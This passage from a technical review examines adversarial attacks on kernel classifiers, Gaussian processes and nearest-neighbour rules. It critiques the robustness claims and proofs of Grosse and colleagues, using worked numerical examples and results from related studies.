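Direct attacks produce a different pattern from the one in the 2021 paper. Han and Rubinstein, whose two-feature example appeared earlier, also used gradient descent to attack SVMs with RBF kernels on real data, varying the kernel's width. The table gives their results for handwritten 3s and 4s, with the widths converted to lengthscales. An attack counted as successful if the SVM misclassified the digit within 30 steps.

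| Lengthscale | Accuracy on unaltered digits (%) | 3s turned into 4s (%) | 4s turned into 3s (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 | 99.5 | 100 | 100 |
| 4.5 | 99.7 | 94.5 | 100 |
| 3.8 | 99.6 | 76.0 | 98.1 |
| 3.2 | 99.5 | 53.4 | 82.5 |
| 2.0 | 99.5 | 14.8 | 11.8 |
| 1.0 | 99.8 | 5.3 | 1.6 |

Accuracy barely changes while the attack's success rate drops sharply. Grosse and colleagues used lengthscales of 1 and 8 for MNIST, which lie on either side of this drop. Because SVMs and Gaussian process classifiers are so similar in form, a gradient attack aimed directly at the two MNIST classifiers would probably have fooled the one with the longer lengthscale much more easily, even though that was the one that resisted transferred L2 attacks.

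The attack succeeds less often at shorter lengthscales because the gap between the classes then spans more lengthscales. Han and Rubinstein measured what share of support vectors, the training points with non-zero weight, had a support vector of the other class within about 2.8 lengthscales. For the 3s, this share fell from 100% at a lengthscale of 4.5 to about 62% at 3.2 and 0.3% at 2.0, and the attack's success fell with it. When the classes are many lengthscales apart, an input that moves away from its own class enters a flat region before the other class influences it.

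Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients are uninformative or misleading, so that gradient-based attacks fail even though nearby inputs would fool the model. Han and Rubinstein designed a better attack for problems with more than two classes and used it to show that much of the apparent robustness came from gradient masking. Plain gradient descent lowers the score of the current class, but the scores of the other classes may fall with it. Their attack lowers the ratio of the top score to the runner-up's score, so the input has to move towards the other class as well as away from its own.

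On all ten digits, with a lengthscale of 1, plain gradient descent succeeded about 24% of the time. The ratio attack succeeded every time, at every kernel width tested on that data. It worked less well on scanned postal digits, where success rose from 38% to 71%, because the runner-up's score was negative and lowering the ratio no longer had the intended effect. It also has no use in two-class problems, where one score is the negative of the other. The ratio attack therefore does not explain the low success rates in the table, though the flat regions make masking the likely cause.

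In their transfer tests, attacks computed with the ratio method on one SVM fooled others, trained on different digits with the same lengthscale of 1, between 65% and 72% of the time. Plain gradient descent with full access to the model succeeded only 24% of the time. A transferred attack does not require the target's gradient, so flat regions offer little protection against it. This probably explains why short lengthscales looked weak against optimised attacks in one study and strong against gradient descent in the other.

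### Stronger attacks on kernel machines

Neither study used the attacks that researchers now consider standard. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) used them to compare several kinds of kernel classifier with neural networks on five image data sets. One of these classifiers, kernel ridge regression, computes its weights as (K + λI)⁻¹Y. With the RBF kernel, its predictions are exactly the predictive mean of a Gaussian process whose noise variance is λ. Another, kernel logistic regression, learns a function close to the hidden function that the Laplace approximation finds.

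Every model was attacked directly with both 100 steps of projected gradient descent and AutoPGD, which adjusts its own step size. The reported accuracy is the lower of the two results. The kernel machines lost accuracy more slowly than ordinarily trained networks as the permitted change grew. The gap reached 40 percentage points in some multiclass tasks and 70 in some two-class tasks. In a few cases, the kernel machines matched or beat networks that had undergone adversarial training, which uses attacked examples.

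This does not contradict Grosse and colleagues, who compared Gaussian process classifiers only with one another. It also does not mean that kernel machines are safe. Yadav and colleagues attacked an SVM with an RBF kernel, trained on pictures of clothing, that was 89.6% accurate on unaltered images. Its accuracy fell to 50.7% when they changed each pixel by up to 0.03, to 8.3% at 0.08 and to almost zero at 0.16. The one-step attacks in the 2021 paper used changes of up to 0.4.

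The evidence is thinner for tables of mixed data, which are closer to the spam and banknote tasks. Yadav and colleagues found kernel machines more robust than a network on two of three such data sets. On one of the two, which concerned phishing websites, the more robust kernel machine was a variant that learns which features matter. Under the smallest attack on that data set, plain kernel ridge regression kept 31.1% accuracy, compared with 42.0% for the network. On the third data set, the network was clearly more robust than both kernel machines.

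#### Does a shorter lengthscale help?

Yadav and colleagues also varied the lengthscale of kernel ridge regression while holding λ fixed. With the Laplacian kernel, exp(−|x − x′|/l), which falls off sharply right next to each training point, shorter lengthscales generally gave higher accuracy under strong attacks and often lower accuracy on unaltered data. With the RBF kernel, which Grosse and colleagues used, the effect was less regular and differed between data sets. Yadav and colleagues write in their summary that a shorter lengthscale increases robustness, but their detailed results for the RBF kernel do not support such a general rule.

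The effect of λ also varied. Small and moderate values made little difference with the Laplacian kernel. Large values improved accuracy under strong attacks on three image sets but lowered it somewhat on unaltered images, and they did not consistently help on SVHN, a set of photographed digits. Kernel smoothness, which is set separately from the lengthscale, tended to reduce robustness on three of four data sets.

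None of these results supports the original prediction that a flat output is safer. They do support a warning in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (2025) that the best settings for clean data are not necessarily the best under attack. This affects the main comparison because Yadav and colleagues chose each model by its accuracy on clean data before attacking it.

#### The check for gradient masking

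Yadav and colleagues repeated the attacks with SPSA, a black-box method that needs no access to the gradient, to check whether misleading gradients had inflated their results. SPSA shifts all the features at once in random directions, then in the opposite directions, and estimates a slope from the difference in the model's loss. If the true gradient were misleading, SPSA should do more damage than projected gradient descent.

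SPSA reduced accuracy less than projected gradient descent in nearly every case. For kernel ridge regression on the clothing pictures, with changes of up to 0.03 per pixel, accuracy was 78.6% under SPSA and 66.3% under projected gradient descent. The exception was a fast approximation to the Laplacian kernel built from random features. On Japanese characters, it kept 84.6% accuracy under projected gradient descent but only 30.1% under SPSA, so most of its apparent robustness was not real.

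The check rules out gradients that don't match how the output changes. It does much less to rule out the problem Han and Rubinstein described, where the gradient is correct but doesn't help the attack. At −0.5 in the two-point example, SPSA would estimate the same slope from the outputs and also send the attack away from the −1 point. In a truly flat region, it would find almost no difference between outputs to measure.

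Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks were developed for neural networks and may make kernel machines look more robust than they are. They consider this unlikely because kernel machines should have smooth loss surfaces, but gradient descent got stuck on smooth surfaces in Han and Rubinstein's experiments. The concern is greatest for short lengthscales, and Yadav and colleagues say they compared lengthscales using only projected gradient descent. An attack that started from training points of the other class and worked back towards the input would be a better test.

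Such a test is especially worthwhile because of one of their results on the Japanese characters. With changes of up to 0.16 per pixel, kernel logistic regression with an RBF kernel kept 73.4% accuracy, while kernel ridge regression with the same type of kernel kept 12.5%. The gap may be real, since the training loss and the tuning differ, but it is very large for two models that are both weighted sums of similarities.

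### How much of the 2021 conclusion survives

The evidence supports the general claim that changing the lengthscale changes which attacks succeed, and no setting has proved safe against all of them. Han and Rubinstein's results also support it, since the ratio attack succeeded against all the SVMs that stopped plain gradient descent on ten digits. Grosse and colleagues found similar trade-offs in attacks other than evasion. A short lengthscale generally made it easier to find out which examples were in the training set, while a long one made the lengthscale itself easier to recover.

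The more specific claim, that short lengthscales are weak against optimised attacks and long ones against one-step attacks, has much less support. It is based on attacks transferred from a particular set of substitute models to classifiers that could not reject inputs. A gradient attack aimed directly at the classifier is also iterative, like the optimised attacks, yet it can fail at short lengthscales. The claim is therefore not a reliable basis for choosing a lengthscale for security.

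Settling the matter would require measuring the distance from each input to the nearest boundary, for classifiers that differ only in lengthscale. Yadav and colleagues estimated such distances by repeatedly narrowing down the smallest change that still let an attack succeed, but they compared types of model. On 388 pictures of clothing, the median estimated distance was larger for kernel logistic regression than for an adversarially trained network. These estimates are upper limits, because a better attack may succeed with a smaller change.

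## A classifier that cannot be fooled: fixed balls around the training points

In all of these experiments, a classifier that withstands the attacks tried may still be vulnerable to others. Grosse and colleagues avoid this problem in their formal argument by starting with a classifier that no attack can evade. They then ask what trade-offs such a classifier requires.

### The rule and the proof

The classifier places a ball of radius r around every training point. It assigns an input x′ the class yᵢ if x′ lies within r of the training point xᵢ, and rejects x′ if it lies in no ball. Grosse and colleagues write ρ both for this radius and for the similarity k(r) between two points at distance r.

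The only assumption about the balls is that every point in the ball around xᵢ truly belongs to class yᵢ. The proof has two steps. Let x be any input and δ any change to it.

1. If x + δ lies in no ball, the classifier rejects it. A rejection is not a wrong class, so the attack fails.
2. If x + δ lies in the ball around xᵢ, the classifier answers yᵢ. By the assumption, the labelling oracle also gives x + δ the class yᵢ, so the answer is right and the attack fails.

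This argument doesn't depend on the size of δ or the starting point x, so it proves that the classifier never gives a wrong class to any input, whether or not an attacker has altered it. Nearly all of this strong result comes from the assumption about the balls rather than from the two-step proof.

### What the training data can and cannot confirm

The assumption concerns the true classes of unlabelled points. In the two-point example, with +1 at 0 and −1 at 2, a radius of 0.9 gives one ball from −0.9 to 0.9 and another from 1.1 to 2.9. If the true border is at 1, the assumption holds and no evasion is possible. If the true border is at 1.3, the true class of inputs between 1.1 and 1.3 is +1, but the classifier assigns them to −1, so an attacker can evade it by moving an input from 0.8 to 1.2. A radius of 0.6 would be safe in both cases, but the user has no way to determine this from the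 data.

The assumption fails if two training points of different classes are no more than 2r apart, because the point halfway between them lies in both balls and would need two true classes. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) reports distances between classes for four image data sets, measured as the largest change to any single pixel. Apart from a handful of very noisy examples, the distance between images of different classes was 3 to 7 times the size of the changes that attackers usually make in experiments. Balls with a radius equal to the usual attack size would therefore pass this check. However, the check covers only the labelled images, and the proof needs the assumption to hold in the space between them too.

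The proof also assumes correct training labels. An attacker who inserts a single mislabelled point into the training data controls the classifier's answer throughout the ball around that point. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that their secure classifier is highly vulnerable to such poisoning.

### The same rule as a nearest-neighbour classifier

If an input lies in any ball, it lies in the one around its nearest training point. It may lie in several balls, but under the assumption they all belong to the same class. The secure classifier is therefore a nearest-neighbour rule with a threshold. It gives the class of the nearest training point if that point is within r of the input, and otherwise rejects the input.

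The threshold matters even when the classes are well separated. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) describes a "misalignment problem", in which an input lies closer to an example of another class than to any of its own. A plain nearest-neighbour rule misclassifies such an input, but the thresholded rule rejects it if its nearest neighbour is more than r away.

Grosse and colleagues also count the constant classifier, which gives every input the same class, as a special case with one training point and an infinite radius. It has the right form, but the proof covers it only if every possible input truly belongs to that class. If there is a second class, the constant classifier gets every input in it wrong. An attacker cannot turn a right answer into a wrong one, because the answer never changes. But Grosse and colleagues' definition of evasion also includes inputs that the classifier got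 wrong from the start, so every input in the second class counts as a successful attack.

Only a constant classifier can answer every input and never change its answer when an input changes slightly. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, mention this as the reason for measuring robustness only around realistic inputs. If a classifier that always answers gives two inputs different answers, it must switch somewhere on the line between them, and inputs near that point are easy to flip. The secure classifier can recognise two classes because it rejects the inputs in a strip between them.

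### The same rule as a Gaussian process

Grosse and colleagues connect this rule to Gaussian processes through two conditions:

1. The Gaussian process rejects inputs by a threshold based on ρ.
2. No input has a similarity above zero to two different training points.

The second condition covers the training points themselves. Each has similarity 1 to itself, so it must have similarity 0 to every other training point. The covariance matrix K is then the identity matrix, the weights K⁻¹y are simply the labels, and the predictive mean at x′ is yₙk(x′, xₙ), where xₙ is the only training point with any similarity to x′. The size of the mean equals that similarity, and its sign is the label. Giving a class only when the mean is at least ρ in size therefore reproduces the balls of radius r. (The long version of the paper prints the rejection interval as −1 + ρ to 1 − ρ. That agrees with the stated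 rule only when ρ is 0.5, and the interval should run from −ρ to ρ.)

An RBF kernel can never meet the second condition, but a kernel with compact support can if the training points are far enough apart. If the similarity reaches zero at a cut-off distance R, which must be larger than r, any two training points must be at least 2R apart. Otherwise, some input between them will be similar to both.

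Grosse and colleagues paraphrase the second condition as zero similarity between any two training points, but that is a weaker requirement, since a distance of R is enough to meet it. For example, if the kernel is 1 − d, where d is the distance and the cut-off is 1, two +1 points at 0 and 1.5 have zero similarity, so K is the identity. An input at 0.75 has a similarity of 0.25 to each point, and its mean is 0.5. With ρ = 0.4, which corresponds to r = 0.6, the Gaussian process labels this input even though it lies outside both balls. An identity matrix is therefore not enough to make a Gaussian process equivalent to the secure classifier, and this gap also affects their Theorem 1.

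### Deleted points and a shared radius

Real training points are rarely so far apart, and Grosse and colleagues suggest deleting some of them to meet the condition. The distance rule ignores class, so this includes deleting points whose close neighbours have the same label. Suppose three +1 points lie at 0, 0.5 and 1, the cut-off is 0.5 and r is 0.4. The three balls cover everything from −0.4 to 1.4. The condition requires a spacing of 1, so the middle point must be deleted. The classifier then rejects inputs between 0.4 and 0.6, even though there are +1 examples on both sides.

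The safety proof does not need this deletion, because balls of the same class can overlap without causing a wrong answer. Only the translation into a Gaussian process rules out such overlaps. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) deletes far less. Its "adversarial pruning" removes the smallest set of training points that leaves differently labelled points at least 2r apart. The method links every pair of differently labelled points less than 2r apart, then looks for the fewest points whose removal breaks all the links. With two classes, a standard matching algorithm finds the exact answer quickly. In the example with three +1 points, the method would delete nothing.

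All the balls also share one radius. If different points would allow different radii, Grosse and colleagues use the smallest, so a single pair of training points can shrink every ball. Halving the radius removes three quarters of each ball's area in two dimensions and more than 99.9% of its volume in ten.

*OCCAM* (2024) reports 4 duplicate images with different labels among 40,000 training images of Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, and 8 among 40,000 from the larger ImageNet-1K. No radius works for two identical images with different labels, not even zero. If every image has a single true class, at least one of the two labels must be wrong. The assumption of correct labels therefore excludes such pairs, but someone still has to find them before setting the radius.

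### Two meanings of learning

Grosse and colleagues conclude that an identity covariance matrix "does not allow any learning", which is right if learning means that training points influence predictions jointly. In the two-point example with an RBF kernel, the weights were ±1.157 instead of ±1 because each point corrected for the other. With an identity matrix, the weights are just the labels, so no training point affects another's weight. Under the second condition, no two points jointly determine the class of an input between them either. The secure Gaussian process therefore only memorises its examples and their surroundings.

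Statisticians usually use a different definition of learning, in which a method learns if its predictions approach the best possible ones as data accumulate. By this definition, nearest-neighbour rules are among the oldest learning methods. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) traces such convergence results to work by Fix and Hodges in 1951 and gives guarantees both for rules that use the k nearest neighbours and for rules that use all neighbours within a fixed radius.

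The secure classifier also improves with data in this second sense. If the assumption holds, its answers are right from the start, and more data increases the share of inputs it answers. Every new training point adds a ball, and with enough points the balls cover nearly everything the data source produces. Grosse and colleagues accept that this may happen with infinite data and restrict their argument to finite samples.

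The Gaussian process version cannot do the same, because its second condition keeps the balls apart, and separate balls leave gaps however much data there is. On a line, they cover at most a fraction r/R, which is 80% with the numbers above. The densest packing of equal discs covers 90.7% of the plane, and in eight dimensions equal balls fill at most 25.4% of the space. This limit applies unless the data fall into small clumps, each covered by one ball. The reply that nearest-neighbour rules converge therefore holds for the thresholded rule but not for the Gaussian process that is supposed to be equivalent to it.

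### Nearest neighbours with unlimited data

A rule can become accurate with more data without becoming robust. Wang and colleagues studied how more data affects the robustness of the k-nearest-neighbour rule, which takes a vote among the k training points closest to the input. For a fixed k, the effect depends on whether labels are certain.

Suppose that 10% of the examples in some region carry the minority label at random. More data then makes the k-nearest-neighbour rule easier to fool there. As the training points become denser, even a small neighbourhood of an input will contain one spot whose k nearest training points all have one label and another spot whose k nearest all have the other. With k = 1 and 50 separate spots, the chance that none has a minority-label nearest neighbour is about 0.5%. A larger fixed k only increases the amount of data needed before such spots appear. In the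 limit, the distance an attacker has to move an input shrinks to zero, while the one-neighbour rule would still be 82% accurate in that region.

Where labels are certain, the same rule is robust. If the closest data to every point within r of an input belong to the input's own class, the rule gives all of those points the right class as the data grow. Grosse and colleagues assume an oracle that assigns each input exactly one class, so nearest-neighbour rules eventually become secure under their own assumptions.

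For uncertain labels, Wang and colleagues proved that robustness approaches that of the best possible classifier if k, the number of neighbours, grows at least as fast as √(dn log n), where d is the number of features and n the number of training points. Their experiment with handwritten 1s and 7s had 784 features and 2,000 training images. Ignoring constants, the formula gives about 3,450 neighbours, more than there are images. Wang and colleagues considered such values impractical and proposed pruning the training set, then using a single neighbour. Under attack, this method did better than the ordinary nearest-neighbour rule on two low-dimensional data sets. On the digits, it did slightly worse against small changes and better against large ones.

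*When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2020) extends the positive result to other methods. If the classes are more than 2r apart, the nearest-neighbour rule converges to a classifier that is both correct and robust at any radius below r. The same holds for kernel classifiers whose similarity falls off fast enough, including those with an RBF kernel, as long as the lengthscale shrinks towards zero as the data grow. These kernel classifiers take a weighted average of the labels without the K⁻¹ correction, so the result does not cover Gaussian processes. It does show that a classifier can be secure in the limit even when many training points jointly influence each answer.

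Accuracy alone would not have guaranteed this. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri give the example of a histogram classifier, which divides the input space into cells and labels each by vote. If the +1 examples lie between 0 and 0.25 and the −1 examples between 0.5 and 1, the cell from 0.25 to 0.5 never receives any examples and gets the default class, −1. The classifier is perfectly accurate on unaltered inputs, but an attacker who can move inputs by 0.1 can fool it on every +1 input above 0.15. In their experiment on two interlocking crescents without noise, the share of test points that were both correct and robust approached 100% for the nearest-neighbour rule but only 50% for the histogram.

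### How much data the balls need

All of these results concern the limit of infinite data, and the amount needed to approach it can be enormous. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, bound the number of balls by comparing volumes, since balls that cover a region must have a total volume at least as large as the region's. In D dimensions, a ball of radius r has volume π^(D/2) r^D / Γ(D/2 + 1), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For a cube with sides of length 1 and balls of radius 0.1, this gives the following lower bounds. The last column assumes that training points and inputs are spread evenly at random over the cube.

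| Features | Balls needed to cover the cube | Training points needed to answer half of all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 22 |
| 3 | 239 | 166 |
| 5 | 19,000 | 13,000 |
| 10 | 3.9 billion | 2.7 billion |

The true numbers are higher, because balls overlap and extend outside the cube. The Gaussian process classifiers of Grosse and colleagues were trained on 500 to 1,500 examples, and even their spam task has 57 features.

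Using larger balls would not make it practical to cover every possible image. On images of the digit 1, Wang and colleagues found that effective attacks at a straight-line distance of 3 already left the true class ambiguous to people, so a safe radius could hardly be larger than that. Even with a radius of 3, covering every possible 784-pixel image would take at least 10²⁷⁹ balls.

### Covering the data instead of the whole space

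Nearly all of those possible images are noise, which a classifier doesn't need to recognise. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that each class lies on a surface with few dimensions inside a space with many, like a sheet of paper, which is nearly two-dimensional, in a three-dimensional room. The number of balls needed to cover such a surface depends on its dimension, not on the number of features.

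An attacker can also move inputs off the surface. The altered inputs fill a layer around it that has as many dimensions as the whole space, and the balls cover this layer poorly. Suppose the surface is flat and two-dimensional, with training points on a regular grid just dense enough for balls of radius 1 to cover it. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's upper bound on the covered share of the layer within distance 1 of the surface then simplifies to π/d, where d is the number of features. The bound is 31% for 10 features and 0.4% for 784. Most of the layer's volume lies close to distance 1 from the surface, where an input is in a ball only if it is almost directly above a training point. With 784 features, the secure classifier would accept every unaltered input on this surface but reject nearly all inputs drawn at random from the layer.

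A plain nearest-neighbour rule does much better here because it also answers outside the balls. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compared it with a model of adversarial training, a learner that is right within a ball around each training point but may do anything elsewhere. They considered two flat, parallel surfaces a distance of 2 apart, one for each class, and an attacker who can move inputs by up to ε. An altered input is at least 2 − ε from the other class, so the nearest-neighbour rule is right whenever a training point of the correct class is closer than that. The balls can have a radius of at most 1, so the ball-based learner needs a training point within 1 of the altered input. For ε = 0.5, every point on the surface must therefore have a training point within 0.87 for the ball-based learner, but only within 1.41 for the nearest-neighbour rule. The ratio of training points needed grows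 exponentially with the dimension of the surfaces, and with ten dimensions the ball-based learner needs about 135 times as many.

They tested this with two-dimensional surfaces in spaces of increasing dimension. With 450 training points, the nearest-neighbour rule resisted every attack they tried at every distance. Adversarially trained networks became easier to fool as the dimension rose. Increasing the training set to 6,498 points helped the networks, but they were still less robust than the nearest-neighbour rule with 450.

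The secure classifier would not have been fooled in this experiment either, but it would have rejected many altered inputs that the plain rule got right. The plain rule's success outside the balls depends on a clear gap between the classes and training points dense enough to outline each surface, and real data may have neither. On handwritten digits, the rule kept 78% accuracy against strong attacks computed on an adversarially trained network, whose own accuracy dropped to 0%. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell did fool the nearest-neighbour rule when they attacked it directly, by moving each digit away from its neighbours in the true class and towards those in other classes. Some of the altered digits had started to look like the class the rule assigned them, so not all of these changes were clearly evasions.

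## Why a Gaussian process that learns leaves the balls

A Gaussian process matches the secure classifier only when no input resembles two training points at once. If the training points are close enough together for an input to resemble two of them, then by Theorem 1 of Grosse and colleagues, either the covariance matrix K is close to the identity or the training points influence predictions jointly, which Grosse and colleagues call learning. A Gaussian process that learns "potentially classifies areas outside the ρ-balls". That is, an input may have a mean above ρ or below −ρ even though its similarity to the nearest training point is less than ρ.

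### Two training points

Suppose two training points with label +1 lie at 0 and 2, with a lengthscale of 1 and no noise. A similarity threshold of ρ = 0.7 corresponds to a radius of r = 0.845, so the balls run from −0.845 to 0.845 and from 1.155 to 2.845. The two points have a similarity of 0.135, so each gets a weight of 1/(1 + 0.135), or 0.881.

The midpoint has a similarity of 0.607 to each training point, which puts it outside both balls, so the secure classifier rejects it. But the contributions from the two training points add up to a mean of 1.068 at the midpoint, higher than the mean at the training points, and the Gaussian process labels it +1.

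By contrast, an input on the far edge of a ball, at −0.845, has a similarity of 0.7 to the nearer training point and only 0.017 to the other. Its mean is 0.632, so the Gaussian process rejects it.

The table compares this with the earlier example, in which the point at 2 has label −1.

| Input | Mean, both labels +1 | Mean, +1 at 0 and −1 at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.845 (outer edge of the ball around 0) | 0.632 | 0.789 |
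| 0.845 (inner edge of the same ball) | 1.068 | 0.216 |
| 1 (midpoint) | 1.068 | 0 |
| Range of inputs labelled +1 | −0.723 to 2.723 | −0.983 to 0.447 |

With equal labels, the Gaussian process accepts inputs in the gap between the balls but rejects a strip about 0.12 wide at each end. Its accepted region has a total length of 3.45, compared with 3.38 for the balls, so learning moves the region much more than it enlarges it. With opposite labels, the accepted region shrinks between the points and extends about 0.14 beyond the balls on the far sides.

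### The general result for a pair

None of this depends on the particular numbers. Let the two training points be a distance d apart, with a gap between their balls. If both labels are +1, the mean at the inner edge of either ball is

[k(r) + k(d − r)] / [1 + k(d)]

This exceeds ρ = k(r) exactly when k(d − r) > k(r)k(d). That is true for any kernel that falls steadily with distance and never reaches zero. The distance d − r is shorter than d, so k(d − r) is greater than k(d), which is greater than k(r)k(d) because k(r) is less than 1. The mean is continuous, so it stays above ρ for at least a short distance outside the ball, and the accepted region always extends into the gap.

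With opposite labels the signs change, and the mean at the inner edge is always below ρ. At the outer edge it is

[k(r) − k(d + r)] / [1 − k(d)]

which exceeds ρ when k(d + r) is less than k(r)k(d). For the RBF kernel, k(d + r) equals k(r)k(d) multiplied by exp(−dr/l²), a factor below 1, so the region always spills on the far sides. The simplest compact-support kernel on a line, 1 − distance, gives the same result when the two training points have any similarity to each other.

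The accepted region can extend far beyond the balls or only negligibly. With an RBF kernel and ρ = 0.7, the Gaussian process accepts everything between two points with equal labels if they are up to 2.88 lengthscales apart. When the points are 6 lengthscales apart, the region extends beyond the inner edge of each ball by about three millionths of a lengthscale. The theorem holds in both cases because it doesn't specify how much of the input space outside the balls the Gaussian process accepts.

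It also gives a slightly wrong condition for a spill, since the earlier example with +1 points at 0 and 1.5 had one even though K was the identity. With compact support, two +1 points cause a spill if d is less than R + r, where R is the cut-off distance, because the edge of one ball is then within R of the other training point.

### The published proof

The proof starts with an upper limit on the mean p at an input x′ outside every ball:

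p ≤ Σᵢ (ρ − κᵢ) [K⁻¹]ᵢ

Here κᵢ is ρ minus the similarity between x′ and training point i, so ρ − κᵢ is that similarity. [K⁻¹]ᵢ is the sum of column i of the inverse matrix. The right-hand side is therefore the mean that x′ would have if every training label were +1.

Grosse and colleagues choose the x′ outside the balls that makes this sum as large as possible. They then distinguish two outcomes:

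- If p is at least ρ, the Gaussian process classifies an input outside the balls.
- If p is between 0 and ρ, no other input outside the balls can reach the threshold either, because x′ was the best candidate. The Gaussian process "is still secure".

The sum's largest value cannot be negative, because every similarity, and therefore the sum, approaches zero far from the data. The proof then repeats the argument for the −1 class, using an input that minimizes the sum.

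These two outcomes cover every possible value of p, so the proof shows only that the Gaussian process either does or does not answer outside the balls, which is trivially true. It gives no reason to expect the process to answer there. For a pair of training points with equal labels, the inequality k(d − r) > k(r)k(d) gives that reason.

An early draft, *Killing Three Birds with one Gaussian Process* (Grosse, Smith and Backes, 2018), words the theorem more defensibly. In that version, learning either involves classifying areas outside the balls or brings no improvement over a Gaussian process whose covariance matrix is the identity. If the secure classifier is already right throughout the balls, a classifier that classifies points only there cannot do better. But this follows from the definition of the secure classifier and has little to do with Gaussian processes.

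### Mixed labels break the bound

The proof's upper limit assumes that changing a label from −1 to +1 can only raise the mean. This would be true if every label had a non-negative influence on every prediction, but K⁻¹ usually contains negative entries.

The predictive mean is a weighted sum of the labels, with weights that depend on the input. *A Joint introduction to Gaussian Processes and Relevance Vector Machines* (2020) calls such methods linear kernel smoothers. In the two-point example, at input −0.845, the label at 0 has weight 0.7107 and the label at 2 has weight −0.0787. If both labels are +1, the mean is 0.632. Changing the second label to −1 raises the mean to 0.789, above the supposed upper limit.

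The limit also fails to settle the question in the other direction. At the midpoint the limit is 1.068, well above the threshold, but the actual mean is 0 when the labels are opposite. So with mixed labels, the proof may choose an input that the Gaussian process rejects, while the Gaussian process classifies a different input that the proof would have ruled out.

Summing the absolute values of the label weights repairs the limit, because this sum is the largest mean that any set of +1 and −1 labels could produce at that input. If the sum stays below ρ everywhere outside the balls, the Gaussian process never answers outside them, whatever the labels. Like the original, the repaired limit only tests whether a given Gaussian process stays inside the balls. It does not show that a Gaussian process that learns must leave them.

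### Learning without leaving the balls

In fact, a Gaussian process can learn in the theorem's sense and stay inside the balls. Take one +1 point and one −1 point with the Laplacian kernel, exp(−distance/l). Suppose an input lies outside both balls, at distance a from the +1 point and distance s from the −1 point. By the triangle inequality, s is at most a + d. With this kernel, k(a + d) equals k(a)k(d) exactly, so k(s) is at least k(a)k(d). It follows that

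mean = [k(a) − k(s)] / [1 − k(d)] ≤ k(a) < ρ

The same argument with the points swapped covers the −1 class. Although the covariance matrix is not the identity and both training points influence every prediction, the Gaussian process never labels an input outside the balls, however many features there are. With l = 1, d = 2 and ρ = 0.7, the balls have a radius of 0.357, and the Gaussian process labels inputs +1 only between −0.357 and 0.250.

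This is a special case, because two training points with the same label would cause a spill under the Laplacian kernel too, and most data sets contain many such pairs. The Laplacian kernel also lacks the compact support that the published version requires, but so does the RBF kernel in the experiments. Still, one exception disproves the claim that a Gaussian process that learns always leaves the balls.

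Noise can also prevent a spill, but the classifier may then reject even its own training points. Without noise, the mean passes through the training labels, as *Introduction To Gaussian Process Regression In Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2023) notes, so the classifier accepts those points. With a noise variance of 0.6, the mean in the example with two +1 points peaks at 0.699, just below the same threshold of 0.7, so the Gaussian process would reject every input.

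#### Two thresholds that stop being the same

The argument also depends on what the user compares with ρ. In the draft, Grosse and colleagues first describe the reject option as a threshold on the similarity to the nearest training point. When the training points are far enough apart, this is the same as a threshold on the size of the mean. When the training points influence predictions jointly, the two rules differ, and the proof uses the threshold on the mean. They acknowledge that this threshold then no longer corresponds to a radius around an individual point.

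A user who kept the similarity threshold would never get an answer outside the balls, whatever K was, but answers inside the balls might still be wrong. Grosse and colleagues point out that several points of one class can outweigh a single point of the other and push the boundary into the single point's ball. Suppose one +1 point lies at 0 and five −1 points lie at 1.7, with l = 1 and a noise variance of 1. At 0.8, which is inside the +1 ball, the mean is −0.19. The threshold on the mean would reject this input, but the similarity threshold would accept it and the sign of the mean would give it the wrong class.

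The user could avoid this by taking the class from the nearest training point, but that just brings back the secure classifier. Joint influence and a fixed-radius guarantee can therefore coexist. The conflict is between relying only on that guarantee and answering inputs it does not cover.

### Losing a guarantee is not the same as being attackable

Grosse and colleagues claim more than this in their summaries. In 2021 they concluded that "any learned GP is vulnerable", and a table in the long version has the entry "iff learned, vulnerable". In her doctoral thesis, *Why is Machine Learning Security so hard?* (2020), Grosse repeats the theorem and proof unchanged and describes vulnerability as inherent once the classifier has learned. The draft contains only the more careful claim that classification outside the balls "might enable" attacks.

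The assumption behind the balls covers only inputs inside them, so a Gaussian process that answers outside them has no guarantee. An input there is an attack only if the answer is also wrong.

The labelling oracle could assign either class to the midpoint between the two +1 training points. If it assigns +1, the Gaussian process is right and the secure classifier has rejected an input it could have classified. People who train a model on examples usually hope it will classify such new points correctly.

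Suppose the true class is −1 from 0.9 to 1.1. The assumption allows this because the strip lies outside both balls. The Gaussian process then confidently misclassifies the midpoint. But a classifier with only +1 training points never outputs −1, so an attacker has no correctly classified −1 input to start from. Adding a −1 training point at 5 provides one, and the mean at the midpoint barely changes, to 1.074. An attacker can now move this input from 5 to 1, where the true class is still −1 but the output is +1, so the attack is an evasion. The move spans four lengthscales, but the definition of evasion doesn't limit the size of the shift.

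The training data and the classifier are the same whether or not the strip exists. The user therefore cannot use K to calculate whether answering at the midpoint makes an attack possible.

#### Three definitions of a successful attack

Whether a move into the strip counts as an attack also depends on the definition. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the definitions in the literature by what they compare the classifier's output on the altered input with:

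| Definition | Comparison | Input moved from 0.8 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | The output on the original input | No attack, since both outputs are +1 |
| Corrupted instance | The true class of the original input | No attack, since that class is +1 |
| Error region | The true class of the altered input | Attack, since that class is now −1 |

This move is also not an evasion under the earlier definition, because the true class has changed. The move from 5 to 1 is an attack under all three definitions.

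Diochnos and colleagues show that the definitions coincide if the classifier is right about the original input and small changes don't alter the true class. The secure classifier's central assumption ensures the second condition only within the ball around each training point. Outside the balls, the same change to an input can count as a successful attack under one definition but not another.

They prefer the error-region definition because it guarantees that the classifier is wrong about the altered input. It also best fits the theorem's subject, because the question outside the balls is whether the classifier's answer is true.

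#### What trained models show

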